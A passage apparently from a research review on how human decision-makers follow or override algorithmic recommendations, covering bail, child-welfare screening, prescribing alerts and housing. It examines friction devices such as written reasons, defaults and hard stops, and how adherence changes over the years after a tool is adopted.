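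Human bias appears to play a much smaller role in these lending decisions than in Kentucky's bail decisions. Lenders have less room for unexplained overrides because examiners review them for discrimination, and a loan officer who refuses a good applicant loses business. Bail judges face neither pressure. But a race-blind recommendation can pass on inequalities in wealth and credit history, and a lender who always follows it will leave those inequalities in place.

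### Experiments on selective adherence

Experimenters can change only the race or income of the person in a case, or measure how the same advice affects decisions about different groups. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people online to predict how criminal defendants would behave. Seeing a risk assessment led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Their deviations from the assessment made predictions less equal and less accurate than the assessment alone. Participants were also poor at judging both the assessment's accuracy and their own.

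A simple adherence rate can miss this pattern entirely. Suppose a tool advises release for 50 Black and 50 white defendants, and jail for another 50 of each:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges follow advice to release | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Judges follow advice to jail | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Overall adherence | 70% | 70% |
| Defendants jailed | 60 | 40 |

The judges follow the tool equally often for Black and white defendants but jail 50% more Black defendants than white ones. Researchers looking for selective adherence need to examine advice to release and advice to jail separately.

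Green and Chen's participants were not officials, who are trained and accountable for their decisions. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) gave judges descriptions of defendants who differed in wealth. According to Fogliato and colleagues, risk information widened the gap in how the judges treated poor and better-off defendants. This suggests that legal training doesn't prevent people from using a score differently for different groups, though a judge in court has a real defendant to consider and hears a lawyer argue for leniency.

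Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. The first tested only whether people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert, and found no sign that they did. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third repeated the test with civil servants and found no such pattern.

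Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results in handling childcare benefits. If so, selective adherence may depend on how alert officials are, but the experiment can't confirm this because it had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may also behave differently from the people in the second study for other reasons.

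### Narrower gaps and better decisions

The tools in Kentucky and Allegheny would have produced different amounts of inequality without overrides. Kentucky's law recommended the same bail decision for every moderate-risk defendant, so any racial gap within that group would have to come from overrides. Allegheny's tool gave Black children much higher scores on average, so almost any substantial disagreement with it would have made decisions more equal.

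Even careless overrides could have narrowed the racial gap. If screeners had followed Stapleton and colleagues' simulated rule but reversed 30 percent of its decisions at random, about 57 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children would have been investigated. The gap would have fallen from 17.9 to about 7.2 points, close to the 7.1 points that screeners' actual decisions produced. The smaller gap therefore does not by itself show that screeners corrected an injustice. If their overrides were mostly random, screeners would also have missed more children in danger and investigated more families needlessly.

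Accuracy can help distinguish useful overrides from random ones, but the evidence from Allegheny is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners using it for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and the screeners for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate overall. But in both analyses, the difference in accuracy between Black and white children was less than half as large for screeners as for the tool alone.

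Rittenhouse and colleagues measured errors before and after the tool arrived, which tests the value of adopting it instead of the value of overriding it. They counted a missed case when screeners dropped a report and a child from the family entered foster care within six months. They counted a needless investigation when no child did:

| Share of reports | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
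|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Needless investigations | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |

Both kinds of error became less common for both groups while the racial gap in investigations narrowed, so the county may not have had to give up accuracy to reduce the gap. However, needless investigations increased among the highest-scoring reports, where the default applied. Some of those investigations may have helped families avoid foster care, in which case they were not needless.

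Foster care placement is also an imperfect test of screening decisions for either race. A child can be in danger but never be removed from home, and the officials who decide on removal may themselves be biased. Stapleton and colleagues add that screeners and the tool predict different things. A screener who investigates because a child needs help today may be making a good decision even if the child never enters foster care.

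## Written reasons, supervisor approval and defaults

Agencies often make it harder to override a tool by asking for a written reason or a supervisor's approval, filling in the recommended decision in advance, or limiting how many overrides each person may make. Allegheny County, for example, deliberately made its highest-scoring reports harder to drop. These measures can reduce the number of overrides without improving decisions.

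### What a cost does to overrides

Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *q* that a recommendation is wrong. Overriding it brings a benefit *b* if she is right and a loss *l* if she is not. Either way it costs her *f* in effort or trouble. She overrides when

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*l* > *f*, or equivalently *q* > (*l* + *f*)/(*b* + *l*).

If *b* and *l* are both 1 and there is no friction (*f* = 0), she overrides whenever she is more than 50 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. If *f* is 0.4, she overrides only if she is more than 70 percent sure. Friction therefore prevents the overrides that people are least sure about.

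Whether friction helps depends on how often the overrides it stops were right. In each office below, staff disagree with 100 recommendations. They are 60 percent sure they are right about 50 of them and 90 percent sure about the other 50, so a friction of 0.4 stops the less confident half. The last two columns show the number of bad recommendations staff corrected minus the number of good ones they spoiled.

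| Office | Right when 60% sure | Right when 90% sure | Net corrections without friction | Net corrections with friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 | 10 |

Friction makes decisions worse in office A, where staff are right exactly as often as they expect to be. But it also raises the share of their overrides that are right from 75 to 90 percent, so a manager who reviewed only the overrides would think the policy had worked. Friction helps office B because its staff are overconfident and the overrides they hesitate over are mostly wrong. In office C, confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so friction halves both the number of overrides and their total benefit.

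If most of a person's overrides are wrong, even a crude way of reducing them helps. This may be true of many of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, since Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm. But the better judges there overrode about as often as the others, so making overrides harder for everyone would have discouraged useful ones too.

### Reasons that someone will read

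Kentucky required judges to give a reason when they set money bail against the recommendation, but they still set it for about 54% of the defendants the recommendation covered. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that always following the recommendations would have raised the pretrial release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. Judges could meet the requirement with a reason such as "flight risk", which is easy to write and fits almost any defendant, so a reviewer has nothing specific to check.

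Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested a more demanding version in a randomised trial, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic that guidelines advised against, the software displayed the guidance and prompted the doctor to enter a justification, which went into the patient's record. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the intervention than without it (uncertainty range 2.9 to 9.1).

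A smaller pilot had found no such effect. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for infections that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7 percent of visits to 5.2 percent in a year, but none of the three interventions tested was significantly associated with the fall. All of the clinicians had taken an educational module beforehand, and they may have prescribed less because they knew researchers were watching. Without a comparison group, a clinic that introduced written reasons could easily have credited them with the whole drop. The pilot was also too small to rule out a large effect. The review gives an odds ratio of 0.98, with a margin of error from 0.42 to 2.29.

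Meeker and colleagues defined an inappropriate prescription as one that went against guidelines, so their measure of quality also measured adherence. This is reasonable for antibiotics, which don't work against the viruses that cause most colds, but it would be much less reasonable for a bail tool that is only slightly better than chance at separating risky defendants from safe ones.

Doctors probably also agreed with the guidance more than Kentucky's judges agreed with their legislature. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic mainly because the patient expects one is not strongly committed to overriding the guidance, so having to defend the prescription to colleagues may stop her. Writing a reason could also make her reconsider, a benefit the cost model doesn't include.

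Requiring written reasons can also lead people to change what they record. If software asks for a justification only after certain diagnoses, a doctor can avoid the question by recording a different diagnosis. Some pretrial officers in Virginia similarly changed answers in the assessment instead of filing an override.

### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

Supervisors in Allegheny County often agree to drop calls that the screening tool flagged for investigation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed 61 percent of automatic referrals for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode the other 39 percent. In a review of research on the tool, the department (2024) cites an earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about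 a quarter.

Neither figure shows how often supervisors refused a request to drop a call. Screeners might have asked to drop 39 of every 100 flagged calls and received approval each time, or asked to drop 78 and received approval for half. Only a record of the requests would show how many overrides the approval rule prevented.

The rule also changed less than its name suggests. Supervisors made the final decision on calls both before and after the tool arrived. Screeners had always collected the information for those decisions, and after the tool arrived they began to recommend a decision too. But dropping a high-scoring call now meant going against a marked default.

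It is unclear whether the approval rule led staff to screen out fewer high-scoring calls. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that staff screened out one in four high-scoring children before the tool was introduced, a share no higher than either of the later figures. Fogliato and colleagues, who counted both periods in the same way, did find that staff screened out a smaller share of high-scoring calls once they had the tool. But staff treated these calls much the same when a fault hid the flag, which suggests that the approval rule did little by itself.

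The county's evaluation can't show whether the approval rule improved decisions, because its results reflect the combined effect of the score, the rule and other changes in procedure. It compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool with 34,000 reported afterwards. In the later group, a larger share of the investigated children needed further help, while children whom staff screened out were generally reported again as often as before.

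### When the decision is already filled in

The county later extended the default to low scores. As of April 2024, the software selected "investigate" for scores of 18 to 20 if the household included a child under 16. It selected "do not investigate" for scores of 1 to 12 if every child was at least 7. Supervisors could change either selection and, according to the county's review, regularly did. In these cases the screen showed a "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" label instead of the number, so staff could no longer tell a score of 18 from one of 20. This makes it harder for them to reserve overrides for the cases where the tool is least certain.

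Preselecting the recommended option can reduce overrides without changing anyone's judgment. Suppose supervisors have time to think carefully about 60 of 100 high-scoring calls and decline to investigate 30 of them. If they decide the other 40 by habit and decline half, they override 50 percent in total. If the software preselects an investigation and they leave those 40 unchanged, the rate falls to 30 percent, although they judge the first 60 exactly as before. Allegheny's staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day, so some of them may well leave the selection unchanged. The county's review reports interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Poland's job centre clerks, who feared trouble from their supervisors, also left most computed results unchanged.

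In Allegheny, it may be harder to override the algorithm to drop a report than to investigate one. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a blog post, says screeners need a supervisor's approval to drop a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one. Its score cut-offs differ from the county's, so it may describe a different version of the policy. Such a rule would make sense if missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary visit. It would also tilt overrides towards investigating, even if overrides to drop reports were more accurate. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that needless investigations rose among the highest-scoring reports, where the default applied, which is consistent with this effect.

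### A block on two drugs

Hospitals can go further and block an order. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2010, using warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taken together, the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened, or a "nearly hard stop". The stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

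| | Existing system | Nearly hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 148 | 194 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 20 (13.5%) | 111 (57.2%) |
| Clinician reordered it | 128 (86.5%) | 83 (42.8%) |

The block cut overrides by half, but it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two with warfarin and two with the antibiotic. None came to harm, but the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because of the delays. The board had initially rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

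Clinicians gave up 111 orders after the block, roughly 28 for each of the four known delays. The trial mainly measured whether they reordered the drug, which doesn't show how much bleeding the block prevented. Nobody can therefore say whether the benefit justified the delays.

Strom considered this combination one of the few drug interactions known to matter, which made it a good candidate for a block. But about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The delays also suggest a weakness in the cost model, because a busy doctor may put off an inconvenient step even for an order she is sure about. The effect of friction can therefore depend on how rushed people are as well as how confident they feel.

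In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom says that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". He gives the example of blocking an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman, because such an order could almost never be justified. The two hospitals later used an alert that prompts a call from a pharmacist, who can ask why the patient needs both drugs.

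### A limited number of overrides

When overrides are limited, using one today leaves one fewer for later, and how much that matters changes over time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who assigns scarce housing to homeless households. By default, each place goes to the most vulnerable household, but the caseworker can override this a fixed number of times to help a household that would benefit more.

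Suppose a decision-maker has one override and two decisions left. In half of all decisions the default is the best choice, and in the other half an override would bring an average gain of 10. Saving the override for the last decision is worth 5 on average, so she should use it now only if today's gain is above 5. She would pass up a gain of 4, even though that override would help someone. With more decisions and overrides, the threshold depends on how many of each remain.

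Pokharel and colleagues prove that doubling the gain from every override would not change how often a decision-maker with a limited number of overrides uses them, because it would also double the value of waiting. The spread of the gains matters more. If a few cases offer very large gains, such as preventing a safety crisis, she should save most of her overrides for late in the period. Waiting is less valuable when gains are similar in size, so she should then use her overrides at a fairly steady rate. In one extreme example with two decisions, the chance of a huge gain makes waiting so valuable that she uses her override on the first decision less than 1 percent of the time.

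The caseworker in the model knows exactly how much each override would help, so she never makes a harmful one. A limit on overrides can therefore only reduce the good she does. The model shows how a sensible person would ration overrides, but it is not a reason to limit overrides by staff who make mistakes.

Pokharel and colleagues used data from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, when caseworkers relied on their own judgment instead of a scoring tool. The records contain no recommendations and no fixed limit on overrides. The researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 household characteristics to predict whether caseworkers would choose an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offers more support. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. These overrides were departures from the caseworkers' usual practice rather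 than rejections of advice.

Caseworkers' exceptions favoured transitional housing more when places had opened up. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of sending a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 percent lower. The odds of sending one to transitional housing against the prediction were 10 percent higher, though that could be due to chance. Pokharel and colleagues think this suggests that vacancies make overrides easier. They argue that available space doesn't fully explain the pattern, because they compared households with the same predicted placement. But the tree used only facts about households, so a caseworker who had to use a shelter because transitional housing was full would still appear to have made an exception.

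The odds of an exception were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. This resembles the early spending in some versions of the model, but the researchers acknowledge that weekend staffing and a different mix of cases on Monday could explain it. They had no measure of how much any exception helped the household.

Virginia's 15 percent guideline for pretrial officers is closer to a real limit, but Riley's interviews can't show whether it improved their decisions.

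### Judges facing an election

Public exposure can discourage overrides even when the formal rules stay the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared bail judges who were up for re-election with judges who were not, before and after competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

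The online appendix by Angelova and colleagues covers 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20 percent of cases, and judges released 67 percent of those defendants anyway. The judges who faced re-election and those who did not had very similar cases and override rates over the whole period, which makes the comparison between them more convincing.

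The quick return to old habits suggests that the judges were responding to pressure rather than coming to trust the algorithm more. Blame for a release that goes wrong hurts them most shortly before a vote. Federal judges likewise departed from sentencing guidelines more often after courts removed the pressure that the PROTECT Act had put on them.

Pretrial misconduct barely changed around the elections, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. But misconduct might have barely changed even if the judges had detained the right people. A fifth of all defendants were recommended for detention, so if the share of them released against advice had fallen from 67 to 57 percent, judges would have detained 2 more people per 100 defendants. If 30 percent of those people would otherwise have been arrested again or missed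 court, misconduct would have fallen by only 0.6 percentage points. The judges up for re-election heard only about 860 cases a quarter, so chance alone could easily move the rate by a full point.

### Fewer overrides and better decisions

The evidence on whether friction reduces overrides is better than the evidence on whether it improves decisions:

| Device | Effect on overrides | Effect on quality |
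|---|---|---|
| Brief reason for money bail, Kentucky | Judges still overrode 54% of recommendations | Not measured separately |
| Justification in the patient's record (Meeker and colleagues) | Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 points | Measured only as agreement with guidelines |
| Supervisor approval and default, Allegheny | Unclear | Not measured separately from the tool |
| Nearly hard stop (Strom's trial) | Fell from 86.5% to 42.8% | Four delayed treatments, benefit to patients unknown |
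| Limit on number (Pokharel and colleagues) | Fewer in theory, no limit in the data | Not measured |
| Upcoming election (Angelova and colleagues) | Judges followed more advice to detain | Little change in misconduct, but a weak test |

Costello and colleagues' trial of trade credit tested friction more directly, by adding a slider that made the recommended credit line easier to adjust. Late payments then fell, mainly among customers about whom staff probably had information the model lacked. This suggests that the effort of overriding had previously prevented some of the most useful overrides.

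## How adherence changes in the years after adoption

Costello and colleagues followed their slider for only two months, and bail judges returned to their usual decisions soon after an election. Such results may be a poor guide to how people will treat a tool after several years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, model three ways people might change with use. They might grow complacent and stop checking the advice, tire of it and start ignoring it, or learn when it is right. Research on Kentucky's judges suggests that people can also drift back to their old habits.

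| Over time, people | Overrides of right advice | Overrides of wrong advice | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow complacent | Fall | Fall | Falls |
| Tire of the tool | Rise | Rise | Rises |
| Learn when it is right | Fall | Rise | Could go either way |
| Return to old habits | Return to the level without the tool | Return to the level without the tool | Usually rises |

People can get much better at judging advice without changing how often they override it. Ana and Ben, the two invented users, both override 20 percent of the advice. If Ben learned to judge advice as well as Ana does, he would go from 64 correct decisions in 100 to 96, with the same override rate.

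Alert fatigue and old habits are hard to tell apart, because someone who ignores a tool decides much as they did before it arrived. Sending fewer and better alerts could help separate the two, since people who were tired of false alarms should start following the tool again, while people who preferred their old way of working should not.

### First exposure and long use

Wang and Baiocchi define the effects of a tool by comparing groups of people at the same moment. In this invented example, a hospital compares four groups of doctors a year after it introduced a diagnostic tool:

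| Doctors | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 70% |
| See it today for the first time | 76% |
| Have used it all year | 72% |
| Used it all year and lost it today | 67% |

The immediate effect is the difference between the second group and the first, a gain of 6 points. The habituation effect is the difference between the third group and the second, a loss of 4 points. Together they give an overall gain of 2 points. The skilling effect is the difference between the fourth group and the first, here a loss of 3 points, which means that a year with the tool has made doctors worse at working without it. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the evidence on whether such a loss of skill happens is at an early stage.

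A hospital that measured only the overall effect might conclude that the tool was barely useful. The two parts suggest that it helps new users a good deal and that something goes wrong later. They don't show whether doctors have started accepting bad advice or ignoring good advice, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors as well. If there were an early loss and a later gain instead, the hospital could let doctors practise with the tool before using it on real patients.

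The comparison also has to be made at a single point in time because other things change over the year. If the tool had improved decisions by 9 points in its first week, its overall effect would have fallen by 7 points over the year, to 2. Habituation would account for 4 of those points. The other 3 would come from the immediate effect falling from 9 to 6, perhaps because the patients had changed or all the doctors had gained experience.

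Few trials can make these comparisons. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use of a tool. Trials that show advice in some cases and hide it in others, as in Dane County, have a particular problem because everyone in them gets less exposure to the tool than they would if it were used in every case.

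If a tool is right 80 percent of the time and constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong, they gain 16 correct decisions per 100 cases and lose 4. Their growing complacency therefore raises their accuracy by 12 points. Under Wang and Baiocchi's model, people in a long trial that hides half of the recommendations would develop only half of this habit, so the trial would understate the gain by 6 points. If people instead tire of false alarms, such a trial makes the tool look better than it would be in full use, because people in the trial see only half as many false alarms. Imai and colleagues checked the Dane County data for effects of earlier cases on later ones and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect them.

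Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and starting or stopping its use at staggered dates for the rest. In their simulations of growing complacency, this design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than a case-by-case trial when the shift was 20 points, and about 833 when it was 10 points. The mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied had only 62 bail judges.

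### Kentucky after the first months

Kentucky's 2011 bail law provides one of the few long records of what happens after courts start receiving algorithmic recommendations. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept reports Stevenson's finding that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but that more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

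The law did much less to get people out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac report that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63 to 67 percent, probably because many of those whom judges spared from money bail would have managed to pay it. Within a couple of years, the rate had fallen below its level before the law.

That last fall can't be due only to judges abandoning the recommendations. If they had fully returned to their old decisions and nothing else had changed, the release rate would have fallen only to about 63 percent. Something else must also have lowered it, such as more serious charges, higher bail amounts or defendants with less money.

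Judges also responded differently to the same law. The median judge released 37 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but some judges released more than 70 percent this way and others almost none. Albright found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more.

Stevenson attributes the erosion to judges returning to their previous habits. They had little reason to change, since The Intercept found no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them. But her study also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after the law. Some judges may have learned from seeing defendants they had released fail to appear, and gone back to money bail for that reason.

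A judge can see when someone she released fails, but not when someone she jailed would have succeeded. If she reacts to each failure without allowing for the successes she can't see, she could become stricter with experience, even if her beliefs were perfectly accurate at first.

### Clinicians who see the same alert again

Doctors see far more recommendations than judges do, so if repetition alone causes fatigue, doctors' records should show it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* claims that clinicians can get so used to dismissing false alarms that they miss real warnings, though it presents this as background rather than as its own finding.

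Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is that clinicians ignore alerts because they get too many, including too many useless ones. The other is that they respond well to a new alert at first and then get used to it. They studied 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 1,000 drug alerts.

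The evidence supported the first version. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10 percent lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These are comparisons between clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have had more complicated patients in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

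Ancker and colleagues found little evidence that acceptance of new reminders peaks early and then falls. They followed six reminders for at least six months each, and only one showed this pattern. It was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

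Acceptance of reminders in general hardly moved either:

| Period | Clinicians in the study | Nurse practitioners | Median share of reminders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 55 | 11% | 18.6% |
| 2011 | 70 | 11% | 19.6% |
| 2012 | 90 | 13% | 20.9% |
| January to June 2013 | 87 | 17% | 18.6% |

Clinicians may still have tired of alerts before the study began. The health centres had used the same records system since 2003, so many clinicians may have seen a "new" reminder after years of clicking through old ones. The drug alert results can't resolve this, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of those alerts and the rate had almost no room to fall.

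Alerts that asked clinicians to help recruit patients for a clinical trial did lose some of their effect. In a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard, cited by Ancker and colleagues, the response rate fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. Recruiting for research is extra work for a busy doctor, and willingness to do it may fade sooner than willingness to give a vaccine.

Repeated overrides for the same patient also need an explanation other than fatigue. Clinicians in New York who overrode a drug alert once overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats for that patient, compared with 58.4 percent when they had accepted it the first time. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to change her mind because the alert appears again. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*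 also found that clinicians were more likely to override each additional alert, but more willing to accept one when over 409 days had passed since the last prescription. It suggests letting doctors "snooze" an alert for a year.

Some clinicians ignore alerts from the start. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians typically described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. One participant felt no alert fatigue because the hospital's alerts had never been good enough to rely on.

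### New staff, different cases and updated tools

Average adherence can change over the years even if nobody changes how they decide, because some decision-makers leave and others replace them. Suppose ten Kentucky judges have equal caseloads, and two who release 70 percent of the covered defendants without money bail retire. If their replacements release 10 percent, the overall rate falls by 12 points, almost as much as the initial rise, even though the other eight judges decide as before.

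The New York study has a milder version of this problem. It grew from 55 to 90 clinicians in two years, and the share who were nurse practitioners rose from 11 to 17 percent by 2013. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts and physicians 0.2 percent. If everyone received the same number of alerts, the larger share of nurse practitioners alone would raise overall acceptance from 0.28 to 0.32 percent, an increase of about 15 percent. Following the same people from year to year avoids this problem, as long as those who stay are typical.

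Comparing new staff with long-serving staff can also help explain a trend in adherence. If Kentucky's judges were returning to old habits, adherence should have fallen less among those who took office after 2011, since they had never set bail without the recommendations. A similar fall in both groups would suggest a change in the cases, or in what voters and colleagues expected. The comparison is imperfect because new judges learn from longer-serving ones.

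If officials record the score and the charge, analysts can more easily account for changes in cases by comparing similar ones from different years. This may not be enough, though. In the flu reminder example, the patients in January had the same age and the same alert as those in October, but more of them had already had the vaccine.

Updating a tool can change the override rate even if users respond to each recommendation as they did before. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of alerts before it removed the irrelevant ones and 86 percent afterwards. That drop could happen without pharmacists paying more attention. For example, if they overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 of those 930, they would still override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86 percent.

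Kentucky also changed its tool, replacing its own risk assessment with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, but the switch probably doesn't account for the erosion. The Intercept reports that it had no effect on how many people were released. The 13-point rise and later fall also cover all defendants, so moving some of them to a different risk label would change the figures only if judges acted on the new labels.

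### Which way the long records point

Few records of a tool's use cover more than two years, and most of those that do show adherence falling. Adherence fell in Kentucky, and Virginia's judges also seemed to rely less on their risk score over time. Polish clerks corrected a few more profiles after the first six months, though still fewer than 4 percent. In the New York clinics, acceptance of reminders stayed flat. The small effects of showing scores in morning child protection sessions also faded, though over a shorter period.

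None of these records shows the steady fall in overrides that growing complacency would produce. The main hint of such a fall comes from coding agents, which experienced users let run without approval more often than new users do. But that evidence compares different people rather than following the same people over time.

Kentucky and Virginia may not be typical, because both tools mostly advised leniency, and judges who stop following lenient advice protect themselves from blame. People might keep following strict advice for much longer. ICE officers rarely overrode recommendations to detain, but Hausman's comparison covers only the period around the 2017 change, so it can't show whether they kept following the new advice in later years.
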